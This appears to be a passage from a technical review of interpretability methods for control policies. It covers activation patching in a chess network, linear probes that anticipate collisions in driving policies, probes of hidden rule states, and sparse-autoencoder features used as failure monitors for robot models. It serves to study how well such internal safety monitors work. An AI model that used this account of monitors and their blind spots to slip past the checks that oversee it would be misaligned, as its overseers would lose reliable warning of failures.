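Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time in layer 10 and found that the landing square of the third move mattered far more than most others. Replacing its activation lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. Leaving aside the altered square and the landing square of the first move, which were bound to matter, the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55. From early to late layers, the largest effect shifted from the altered square to the third move's landing square, and then to the first move's.

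One head in the twelfth layer seemed to make the last transfer. Its weight from the first move's landing square to the third's was often large, and in 29.8 per cent of puzzles it was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. This pattern was suggestive, like the evidence in most attention studies. The researchers then set that one weight to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

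Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of a particular piece. If the third move is a rook move, the "rook heads" might compute what the rook would do from its new square. Blocking the flow of information out of that square in those heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little impact. These controls make the result persuasive because they show that removing a few weights does not by itself break the network.

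Here the map was a useful source of hypotheses, and the interventions provided the evidence for choosing among them. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. It covers unusually difficult positions and a single line of play, and it doesn't give the exact algorithm. The selected puzzles also contain far more sacrifices than usual, and the effects are weaker when the opponent doesn't capture on the square of the first move.

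*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), a later study of the same network, found that even good patching experiments can leave open whether a computation decided the final move. The study applied Leela's final move-choosing step to the activations of earlier layers to see which move the network would have played had it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the full network played a different one. The look-ahead was still working in these positions, since patching the landing square of the third move still affected the odds of the correct move, though somewhat less than in solved puzzles.

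The late layers were overriding the winning move in favour of safer play. The winning moves were mostly checks and captures, and 87.3 per cent of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, but in 68.3 per cent of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from these cautious preferences, the network found the correct move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. So a component can pass every causal test of its role and another part of the network can still override it. In 63.4 per cent of the puzzles, the winning move was still the network's choice after the last attention step, and only the final feed-forward network overturned it, which no attention map could have revealed.

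## Can risk be read from a policy's activations with probes?

Attention maps leave out the feed-forward networks and the residual stream, where much of a policy's computation takes place. But a researcher can apply probes to any activation in the network.

Suppose we want to know whether a driving policy represents an imminent collision. We let the frozen policy drive several hundred episodes and save the activations of one layer at every step. The simulator's log supplies a label for each saved vector $z$: 1 if a collision followed within two seconds, and 0 if not. A linear probe then learns a vector $w$ and a number $b$, and computes

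$$\text{score} = w \cdot z + b$$

A probe predicts a collision when its score exceeds a threshold. For questions with several possible answers, the probe learns one vector per answer and picks the answer with the highest score. *Progress Probes $P^2$* follows this procedure for the robot model π0.5 and records the activations of every layer.

### Ruling out easy successes

A network computes its activations from its input, so it can make information about the scene easier to extract but can't add any. Time-to-collision, for example, requires dividing distance by speed, which a linear probe on the raw input can only approximate. If the policy has already done the division, a linear probe on its activations will score higher. Researchers therefore also train the same kind of probe on the raw input and report the difference between the two scores.

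A Constrained Decision Transformer receives its remaining budget as a number in its cost token, so a probe on the raw input recovers it perfectly. Probing the activations for the budget is therefore almost pointless, and we need an intervention to learn anything more.

*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) shows how much a comparison with depth readings can matter. It tested how well signals from navigation agents that follow written directions predict collisions, using ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous moment scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is guessing). For first contacts, depth readings scored between 0.714 and 0.851, while signals from the policies' outputs scored between 0.478 and 0.645. Hidden activations may be more informative than outputs, but a probe on them could still do worse than the depth sensor, and the comparison is needed to detect this.

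A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for language models in which every word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can predict them on new text only by learning the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure, in effect, as

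$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}$$

A probe that scores 0.85 on real labels and 0.80 on random ones has a selectivity of 0.05, and much of its accuracy may come from the probe learning the labels itself rather than from what the policy represents. On one grammatical task, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

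In driving, a probe is more likely to memorise places. If collisions cluster at certain junctions, a probe can predict them by recognising the junction, without any information about other cars. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its probes predict whether transplanting a language model's hidden state will succeed, and success depends partly on the state's position in the chain of reasoning. The study trains a control probe on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, so the control can still use position. All 50 main probes beat this control. A driving study could shuffle labels among moments at the same junction.

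Scores on shuffled labels also show how far a result can differ from chance by luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) plots these scores as a band. Before the model had written out its reasoning, probes for its eventual decision scored within or near that band at every layer. This was true for the base policy and for two versions trained further by reinforcement learning.

Dangerous moments are rare, so plain accuracy is misleading. If 50 of 1,000 moments precede a collision, a probe that always predicts safety is right 95 per cent of the time. Another probe might catch 40 of the 50 and raise a false alarm at 95 of the 950 safe moments. This probe is far more useful, but its accuracy is only 89.5 per cent. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on dangerous and safe moments, giving 50 per cent for the first probe and 85 per cent for the second.

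The test data must also come from different episodes than the training data. Successive steps are very similar, so a random split that put step 200 in the training data and step 201 in the test data would test the probe on nearly the same data it was trained on.

### Where will the other cars be?

Jeon and colleagues probed three driving models trained in different ways. The first is a Transformer-based policy trained by behaviour cloning, or imitating recorded drivers. The second is a policy trained by reinforcement learning with the widely used PPO algorithm. The paper describes this network as feed-forward, so its results may be more informative about reinforcement learning than about attention. The third, SMART, was trained on recorded traffic to predict the paths of many road users at once.

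The probes predicted where a surrounding car would be one, two, three and four seconds later, as a cell in an 8-by-8 grid around the agent's car. Each cell is 12.5 metres wide, or more than three typical lanes, so even a correct prediction often doesn't show whether the car will hit the agent or pass beside it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the grid is coarse. The probes therefore test for a rough traffic forecast, which is only one component of risk.

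They also trained probes to predict the agent's own future position, and compared every probe with one trained on raw inputs. The figures below show how much higher the probes on activations scored than those on raw inputs, for policies trained on 10,000 scenes. The scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rarely occupied cells as heavily as common ones.

| Policy | Position probed | 1 second ahead | 4 seconds ahead |
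|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-cloned | Other cars | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Reinforcement-learned | Other cars | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Behaviour-cloned | Own car | +0.16 | +0.19 |
| Reinforcement-learned | Own car | +0.29 | +0.28 |

In both policies, the future of the policy's own car was much easier to decode than that of the surrounding traffic. The cloned policy's score stayed below 0.10 for other cars but exceeded 0.50 for its own. Its later layers also contained less information about other cars than its earlier ones, possibly because the network discards these details after using them, but the difference is small.

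According to the paper's text, the reinforcement-learned policy is still ahead of the cloned one on other cars at 10,000 scenes. But its table shows a lead only at two seconds, and that lead is tiny (0.047 against 0.045).

Training the reinforcement-learned policy on 10,000 scenes instead of 1,000 cut its collision rate from 6.0 to 2.3 per cent. The gain from probing its activations rather than the raw input for other cars four seconds ahead also fell, from 0.07 to slightly below zero. A safety auditor who treated this gain as a measure of caution would have wrongly ranked the 1,000-scene version as more cautious. The gain may have shrunk partly because the raw-input probe improved. Jeon and colleagues suggest that agents trained together drive more predictably, which helps that probe too.

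With more data, the activations' advantage became more concentrated on cars that would be near the agent one second later. But among nearby cars, the policies didn't clearly favour those coming closer over those moving away. Attention maps have a similar problem, since the weight on a car may track its distance and have little to do with danger.

### The last second before a crash

Jeon and colleagues then examined the probes' outputs in episodes that ended in a collision. For each grid cell, they plotted $(w-a)/a$, where $w$ is the probability that the probe assigned shortly before the crash and $a$ is the average over whole episodes. If the probability that a car will be in a certain cell averages 0.02 and rises to 0.05 shortly before the crash, the plotted value is 1.5.

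For the cloned policy, the pattern was weak and diffuse four, three and two seconds before impact, and became clearly concentrated around the agent's own car only in the final second. The reinforcement-learned policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had too few cases to plot. The paper concludes that both policies emphasise the relevant car too late to avoid it.

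This is plausible, but analysing only crashes biases the sample towards it. A policy that predicts a conflict early will usually avoid it, so the episode never enters the analysis. Late predictions in crashes therefore don't show that the policy's predictions are late in general. To test that, we would need the same plots for close calls in which the policy braked in time. Part of the final rise is also unavoidable, since another car is always close by just before a collision. The plots compare the probe with its own average and not with a probe trained on the raw inputs, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from the policy.

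### Editing the prediction

Researchers can also intervene on a network by adding a probe's vector $w$ to its activations, which should make the network behave as if the probed fact were true. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) provided the template for this kind of experiment in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learned by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. Its network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from step to step, and it has no attention layers.

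For each square of the maze, the probes predicted whether the agent would next step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would next push a box off it and in which direction. Probes on activations did far better than probes on the raw board. Bush and colleagues then designed 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never step here" to squares on the short path and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long path. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer.

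Random vectors of similar size still succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent of cases, with large variation from one vector to another. In a second set of levels, where the edit concerned a box's route, the probe's vectors succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases and random vectors in 4 to 32 per cent. An edit can therefore produce the expected behaviour quite often just by disrupting the network, so a success rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for random vectors.

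Jeon and colleagues adapted the method to driving. They edited the early-layer activation for one surrounding car and used a probe on a later layer to see whether the agent's plan changed. In some scenes, they placed the other car's predicted path across the agent's to test whether the agent would plan around it. In others, they replaced the network's wrong prediction for the other car with the correct one.

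| Model | Plan adapted to an inserted conflict | Plan improved after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-cloned | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement-learned | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

Correcting the prediction improved the plan in 20 of 34 cases across the three models. The cloned policy changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases where that was the expected response, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 where it was expected to.

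These results support a causal link from predictions about other cars to the agent's plan, but the strength of that link is hard to judge. The study tested random labels in only five illustrated cases. In two, the plan did not change, and in two others it headed for the wrong place or zigzagged. The study gives no success rate for random edits across all the scenes, and the Sokoban results show why its rate of around 60 per cent should be compared with one. The "plan" is also a probe's output, so the reported reduction in collisions occurred only in the decoded paths.

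### One alarm from three risk directions

A probe can be trained to predict failure directly instead of forecasting traffic. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trains such a probe on three driving models, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD. These models learned mainly from recorded driving, not by reinforcement learning. Each keeps separate vectors for other road users, for its own car's motion and plan, and for map elements such as lanes and stop lines.

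The models drove 220 simulated routes, and the probe's training, validation and test data came from different routes. A moment counted as risky if a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route followed within two seconds. Liang and colleagues learned one risk direction for each kind of vector. After normalisation, the vector $x_n$ of element $n$ receives the score

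$$\ell_n = w_s \cdot x_n + b_s$$

where $s$ is road user, own car or map. Pooling then combines the scores of all $N$ elements into a single warning between 0 and 1:

$$r = \sigma\left(\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\ell_n/\tau}\right)\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into that range, and $\tau$, which was 1 in the main experiments, sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose nine elements score −4 and one pedestrian scores 3. Averaging the scores would give a warning of only 0.04, despite the pedestrian's high score. Taking the maximum would give 0.95, and the formula gives 0.67. But adding ten more harmless elements to the scene lowers the formula's warning to 0.51, even though the pedestrian is just as much at risk.

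During training, additional outputs predict whether the coming failure is a collision with a moving road user, a collision with a static object, or a broken rule. This extra task raised the general warning's ROC-AUC on DriveTransformer from 0.793 to 0.833.

The comparison below is with temporal consistency, a monitor that checks for sudden changes in the model's plans and controls. In the last two columns, each method raises false alarms at no more than 5 per cent of safe moments. The average lead counts a missed failure as zero seconds.

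| Model | Method | ROC-AUC | Failures caught | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Probe | 0.833 | 50% | 0.70 s |
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 51% | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | Probe | 0.868 | 73% | 1.12 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 57% | 0.77 s |
| VAD | Probe | 0.853 | 71% | 1.23 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 72% | 1.16 s |

For the failures it caught, the probe gave roughly 1.4 to 1.7 seconds of warning, out of a possible two. It had a clear advantage on UniAD, but on the other two models it caught no more failures than the simpler monitor. Liang and colleagues chose these alarm thresholds on the test routes, which makes the results a little optimistic. The signal also carried over to new routes when they fixed the thresholds in advance. On those routes, the probes caught 50 to 72 per cent of failures and raised false alarms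 at 2.7 to 6.4 per cent of safe moments.

Activations can therefore contain a warning more than a second before a failure, yet the policy still fails. One explanation is that the probe mostly detects the policy's own bad manoeuvre. On DriveTransformer, removing the vectors for the agent's own car and retraining cut the share of failures caught from 50 to 31 per cent, while removing the vectors for other road users left it at 51 per cent. If the car has already begun an unsafe turn, the probe may well be able to predict the crash from the car's plan, even if the network does not represent the oncoming traffic as a danger.

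The map scores are more relevant to constraints. Averaged over the three models, they rose markedly before rule violations but only modestly before collisions. The rise before violations might signal that a rule is about to be broken, or it might reflect the approach to a junction, where traffic lights and stop signs are. Shuffling labels within junctions could separate the two explanations, but the comparison includes neither such a control nor a probe on the raw sensor input. Liang and colleagues caution that the scores show associations and that causal claims would require interventions.

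### Rules that need a memory

Some constraints can't be checked from the present scene at all. Suppose a kitchen robot must never touch the salad after handling raw chicken. The salad looks the same whether or not the robot has touched the chicken, so the robot needs to keep track of one fact about the past. A finite automaton makes that fact explicit. It is a list of states with a table that gives the next state for every event. Any rule of the form "never B after A" needs only three states:

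| Current state | A (chicken) | B (salad) | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Armed | Clear | Clear |
| Armed | Armed | Violated | Armed |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The automaton labels each step with the true state (clear, armed or violated), so we can test whether a probe can recover that state from the policy's activations. A Transformer that receives only the last 20 steps has difficulty tracking the state, because chicken handled 21 steps ago is no longer in its input.

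*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses hidden automata to test whether agents trained only by reward learn the state they need. An episode is a string of symbols. The agent chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and the environment draws one at random on the rest. The agent observes the symbols but never the state, and earns a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. Most of the agents are recurrent networks, trained with PPO.

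Allchin's probe score allows for the fact that some states are more common than others:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}}$$

where "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the commonest state. If that is 60 per cent and the probe reaches 80 per cent, recovery is 0.5. Allchin also trained the same kind of network to name the state directly, with the right answers supplied. It learned to do so almost perfectly, so when the probe fails on a reward-trained agent, the network's size is not to blame.

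The measurements distinguish two kinds of failure that reward alone cannot: a "perception gap", where the agent's state is not decodable, and a "planning gap", where the state is decodable but the agent still earns too little reward. In a task where the string had to end in 1000, the probe did well but the agent earned only 41 per cent of the best achievable reward. Over nine tasks with clearly suboptimal reward, the probe beat the majority guess by between 0.03 and 0.65.

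Whether the agent learned to track the state from reward depended heavily on the rule. In the chicken rule, event A leads to "armed" from both "clear" and "armed", so the robot can then forget which state it was in before. In a permutation automaton, no event leads to the same state from two different ones. The simplest example accepts strings with an even number of 1s. Every 1 swaps "even" and "odd", so the agent has to keep track of every 1. A single random symbol late in the episode also makes both outcomes equally likely, whatever the agent did before, so the reward contains almost no information about its early choices. Allchin proposes this as the likely reason such rules are hard to learn, but does not claim to have proved it.

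The main test used 153 randomly generated automata:

| Type of automaton | State not decodable | Decodable, but low reward | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation (103) | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other (50) | 20 | 13 | 17 |

This is fairly good news for safety rules. "Never B after A" is not a permutation automaton, and neither is a limit such as "at most three violations", since the count no longer matters once the limit is broken. Agents trained only by reward also solved hand-built tasks of these kinds, including one that required them to obtain a credential and submit it later, and one with a quota. But 20 of the 50 non-permutation automata also failed the probe, so a rule can have this structure and still fail.

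Allchin's tasks also differ from ordinary constraints because the rule determines the whole reward, which gives the agent a strong incentive to learn it. A real constraint is usually a penalty added to some other goal, and the robot could avoid the penalty by never touching salad. It would then have a perfect safety record without representing the rule. Allchin found high reward without a decodable state in only 2 of the 106 automata that failed the probe. However, the selection excluded tasks that random play already solves, and such shortcuts may be more common where the rule is a side condition.

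In a counting task where the agent earned about half of the best achievable reward, Allchin added an extra symbol that showed the true state on one step in ten and was random otherwise. The agent's share rose to 90 per cent, and the probe's margin over always guessing the majority class more than doubled. Occasionally showing a policy the status of a constraint may therefore be a better way to make the policy track it than relying on the penalty.

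### Does the agent use the decoded state?

Allchin then edited the activations along the decoded direction to change the represented state, and checked whether the agent switched to the action that the automaton prescribes for the new state. This is closer than the driving experiments to the test that a constraint signal needs, because Allchin could predict a particular action and measure the agent's action directly.

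In seven policies that had received extra training to predict the true state, the edit produced the prescribed action in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for random directions of equal size. The more relevant test used agents that had learned a task from reward alone. Across five training runs on that task, the edit succeeded in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, and random directions in 4 to 7 per cent. In two of the runs, the edit did no better than random directions. The same reward and architecture can therefore produce one agent that uses the decoded state and another that shows no sign of using it.

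The evidence for Transformers is thinner. A plain Transformer trained on the correct answers failed to track parity (even or odd) on strings longer than those in its training, while the recurrent network succeeded. Allchin also tried the method on Qwen2.5 language models, which are Transformers, but calls these results preliminary. On short strings, the state was already partly decodable before any reinforcement learning. In one later run, the policy's reward collapsed to 6 per cent of the optimum, but a probe still recovered the state with a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with less than 0.20 for guessing.

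### What a failed probe and a successful one establish

If a probe for "armed" scores no better than its controls, we can conclude only that this kind of probe could not recover the state from these activations on these episodes. The state may still be there in a nonlinear form, in another layer, or spread over several token positions. Allchin checked for a nonlinear form by using small neural networks as probes, and 103 of the 106 failures remained failures. A policy may also use information that a probe fails to recover. In Huang and Chang's shape-counting network, changing certain activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little from them.

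A probe's failure to find a signal is more informative when the same probe has succeeded on a network known to contain that signal. To test a probe for the remaining budget, a researcher could train one policy with a cost token and another with only a penalty in its reward. If the probe finds the budget in the later layers of the first policy but not in the second, the failure is less likely to be due to a weak probe. The second policy may still obey the limit by acting cautiously in general.

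If a probe beats both the raw-input and the shuffled-label controls, we can claim that the network has made the information easier to extract. An untrained network of the same design is a useful further comparison, since even random layers can make some quantities easier to decode. Beating these controls doesn't show that the policy computes the quantity itself, because a probe for collisions may depend on speed, the type of junction, or a manoeuvre that has already gone wrong.

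To show that a policy uses the information a probe reads, researchers must intervene on the activations and find that the action changes more than it does under random changes of the same size. Bush and colleagues did this for plans, and Allchin did it for the states of hidden rules, both mainly in recurrent agents.

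## Can sparse features separate one hazard or failure from another?

Researchers can use a probe to detect only what they have chosen in advance and have labels for, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites a policy's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any step. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning. A driving policy might have one feature for cyclists and another for red lights, for example, and a researcher could check which was active before a crash.

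### Why one number has several meanings

The coordinates of an activation vector rarely mean anything on their own. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to driving models, gives the usual explanation: networks often learn more features than they have dimensions, so several features share each coordinate. Researchers call this superposition.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates and represents three things: a pedestrian ahead as (1, 0), a red light as (−0.5, 0.87) and a wet road as (−0.5, −0.87). A first coordinate of −0.5 could mean a red light or a wet road, and 0.5 could mean a pedestrian together with either. Both coordinates together distinguish these cases, since only a pedestrian and a red light give (0.5, 0.87). But if all three are present, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore works well only when few of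 the represented things are present at once, which sparse autoencoders also assume.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$ with one number per feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that code:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i u_i$$

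ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $u_i$ is a direction of length 1 in the activation space, and $m$, the number of features, is usually larger than the number of coordinates. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, penalises each active feature in proportion to its strength, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

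The alternative, top-K, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest numbers in the code. Suppose an activation contains four features whose directions are at right angles to one another, with strengths 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the L1 loss is lowest when each strength falls by 0.5, or to zero if it is already below 0.5, giving 2.5, 0.7, 0 and 0. Top-K with $K = 2$ gives 3.0, 1.2, 0 and 0. It doesn't shrink the features it keeps, but it allows the same number of features in a quiet scene as in a crowded one. A variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average number over many activations.

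Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used the L1 version on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters. They expanded 4,096 coordinates into 16,384 features. On one group of tasks, about fifty features were active at a time, and the reconstruction missed about a fifth of the variance in the activations.

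The features come without names, so someone has to compare each one with what was happening when it was active, either by watching recordings or by using labels from the simulator. Ahmed and colleagues matched features to a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". Matching features this way still requires labels, though only after the features have been learned, and a feature for a hazard missing from the list stays unnamed.

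### A precise feature can miss most hazards

The usual measure of how well a feature fits a concept is its precision:

$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{feature active}) = \frac{\text{steps with the concept and the feature active}}{\text{steps with the feature active}}$$

Coverage, or recall, reverses the condition: it is the share of the concept's steps on which the feature is active.

Suppose a driving log has 10,000 steps, of which 1,000 are hazardous. A feature is active on 80 steps, and 76 of those are hazardous, perhaps because it responds to cyclists overtaking on the right. Its precision is 95 per cent, so there is very probably a hazard when it is active. But its coverage is only 7.6 per cent. It is inactive on the other 924 hazardous steps, so we learn almost nothing from its inactivity. This feature could still be named "hazard" under the rule of Ahmed and colleagues, which requires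 a precision of at least 90 per cent, a coverage of at least 5 per cent and at least 50 active steps.

Combining features may raise coverage, but it can also lower precision. If ten such features are active on the same 76 hazardous steps and each adds four different false alarms, the group has 76 correct steps and 40 false ones. Its precision falls to 66 per cent, with no gain in coverage.

This happened in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper's agent plays a board game in which it must sort nine objects into four buckets. A hidden rule assigns each shape to a bucket, and the game rejects any move that breaks the rule. There are two possible rules, and no shape goes in the same bucket under both, so one rejected move is enough to tell them apart. The agent is a six-layer Transformer that first learned to make valid moves by imitating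 scripted examples and was then trained by reinforcement learning.

Tan and colleagues selected features with a precision of at least 80 per cent for the chosen bucket. Together, these features were active on every decision in which the agent chose that bucket (100 per cent coverage), but the precision of the groups averaged only 51 per cent. For shapes, coverage was 79 per cent and group precision 72 per cent. These figures may also overstate how well the method works. The autoencoder's loss included a term for preserving the agent's action scores, and the action is the choice of shape and bucket, so training directly encouraged some of the agreement.

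One of the more interesting individual features was active at the start of an episode when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. This is consistent with the agent trying one rule before it knows which is in force. Another was active when the agent correctly put a square in bucket 2, as the other rule requires. But a feature for the rule itself would have to be active for every shape while that rule was in force, and Tan and colleagues don't report one. They also didn't change any features, so all of these results are associations.

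### Predicting failure, and saying which failure

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) looked for features that predict whether a robot will complete its task. They ran OpenVLA, which learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, on ten simulated household tasks with 50 starting positions each. It succeeded in 51.6 per cent of the 500 attempts. A top-K autoencoder with 2,048 features and $K = 64$ predicted the outcome of held-out attempts about as well as the raw activations (ROC-AUC of 0.81 against 0.80).

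A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues therefore restored saved moments from the failed attempts and let the policy continue about four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. They placed the point of no return where these continuations stopped succeeding. Before that point, the predictor's ROC-AUC was 0.71. With a strict alarm threshold, it caught 33 per cent of failures in time and raised a false alarm in 14 per cent of successful attempts. With a loose threshold, these rates rose to 88 and 64 per cent.

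Some of the predictor's ROC-AUC of 0.71 may come from recognising the task. Success rates ranged from 12 per cent for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80 per cent for shelving a book, and ranking all 500 attempts by their task's success rate alone would give a ROC-AUC of about 0.70. This comparison is rough because the samples differ, but the study's only baseline is always guessing the more common outcome.

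The same problem affects the features associated with failure. For each feature, Rogers and colleagues took the 30 attempts with the strongest sustained activation and counted the failures. Four features had 29 failures out of 30, but for three of them, all 30 attempts came from the task with the two moka pots. The robot failed that task 88 per cent of the time, so we would expect about 26 failures for any feature that only detected the task.

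The remaining feature, number 480, is better evidence because its 30 attempts came from four tasks. It was often active when the arm stood nearly still beside an object it had failed to lift. On a microwave task, though, an automatic description of the feature mentioned only a mug near the open door. Rogers and colleagues did not change any features, and they regard them as markers of failure rather than causes.

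Ahmed and colleagues used only features with tested names, so each alarm from their monitor can be traced to what was unusual. For example, if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the alarm indicates that the policy was about to close the gripper too early. They tested the monitor on three vision-language-action models (OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and π0.5). On π0.5 in simulation, the named features had a ROC-AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activations. Monitoring the named features caught 99 per cent of failures, typically ten steps after they began, and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successes. On a physical robot, the main monitors did not clearly beat chance, partly because the operator ended failing attempts after about two seconds.

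Telling failures apart was much harder. A language model diagnosed each OpenVLA failure from the record of named features and got the type right in only 15 of 48 cases. A simple mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16. On a physical robot, the language model correctly diagnosed 3 of 8 failures to place a lid on a pot. It mainly confused never grasping the lid with grasping it but not placing it, because features for holding the lid were briefly active in attempts where the robot never held it. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to their list of concepts, which lacks the stages that distinguish one failure from another. So these features indicate in simulation that something is wrong, but they don't yet reliably identify the type of failure.

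### Changing a feature and watching the robot

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether OpenVLA's named features affect its actions. They held one feature at a high value throughout an attempt and measured the share of steps in which the arm moved as the feature's name predicted. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, that share rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Random directions of the same size barely changed it. This is strong evidence that those features affect movement, but they represent commands such as "move up". Ahmed and colleagues didn't run the same test on features for states such as "bowl grasped", and they didn't prevent or cause a particular type of failure by changing a feature.

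In π0.5, the same test moved the arm the wrong way. Raising a feature that predicted movement in one direction lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent. Supervised probes also gave the wrong direction, so the autoencoder did not cause the reversal. Amplifying a feature that accurately predicts braking could likewise reduce braking.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, switched features off. They first used the movement of the robot's hand to locate recurring events in recorded runs, such as a grasp or a release. They ranked features by whether their activation spiked or changed level at those moments. To remove feature $i$, they subtracted $z_i u_i$ from the activation and left the rest unchanged, including the part the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct.

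That precaution was necessary because replacing OpenVLA's activations with full reconstructions in a middle layer made the robot fail every attempt, even though the reconstructions captured 99.9 per cent of the variance. Doing the same in the last layer reduced success from 68 to 34.8 per cent. The small part of the activations that an autoencoder misses can evidently be essential to the policy.

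The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, after removing one feature at a time. The π0.5 columns are for the twelfth layer of the model's vision-language backbone and the twelfth layer of its action expert, which produces the movements.

| Features removed | OpenVLA, last layer | π0.5 backbone | π0.5 action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing at events | −19.2 | −2.7 | −96.4 |
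| Most active near events | −4.2 | −2.2 | −96.2 |
| Most active overall | −4.5 | −2.8 | −96.4 |
| Random | +0.7 | −1.0 | −8.1 |

In OpenVLA, features tied to events clearly matter more than others. In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature makes the robot fail. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity to feature removal rather than evidence that each feature has a specific role.

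Even the OpenVLA result is less specific than it looks. Jin and colleagues selected features from the events of one task, then removed each one during that task and a different one. Success fell by 17.8 points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. The features seem to contribute to skills that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

Deleting a feature can make a car drive worse in general, which a safety researcher could easily mistake for a specific effect. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in 2 per cent of drives and runs a red light in 3 per cent, and deleting a "pedestrian" feature raises pedestrian collisions to 12 per cent. If red-light violations stay at 3 per cent, the feature probably has something to do with pedestrians. If they rise to 13 per cent, the deletion has probably made the car drive worse in general. The best evidence that features separate the two failures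 would be a second feature whose deletion raises red-light violations and leaves pedestrian collisions unchanged.

Tests that alter a feature also need to control for the size of the change. Jin and colleagues partly suppressed one selected feature in π0.5's action expert, and success fell from 99 to 77 per cent. An equally large change along a direction found by principal component analysis, a much older and simpler method, lowered it to 79.5 per cent, and one along a random direction lowered it to 89 per cent. In another test, amplifying either of two features made the robot lift a bowl 6 to 7 centimetres higher while still completing the task. One of these features came from the ranking, and the other was picked at random.

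### Would another training run find the same features?

The features also depend on the random seed used to train the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a language model and found that only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. Top-K autoencoders were more sensitive to the seed than L1 autoencoders, even at equal sparsity.

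The robot studies fit this pattern, though they measured different things. Ahmed and colleagues found that L1 autoencoders trained from two different starts shared 81 to 83 per cent of the named OpenVLA features. Jin and colleagues used BatchTopK autoencoders and found that at most two of the five highest-ranked features matched between starts. Even so, removing each autoencoder's top three features from π0.5's action expert always lowered average success by 67 to 89 points.

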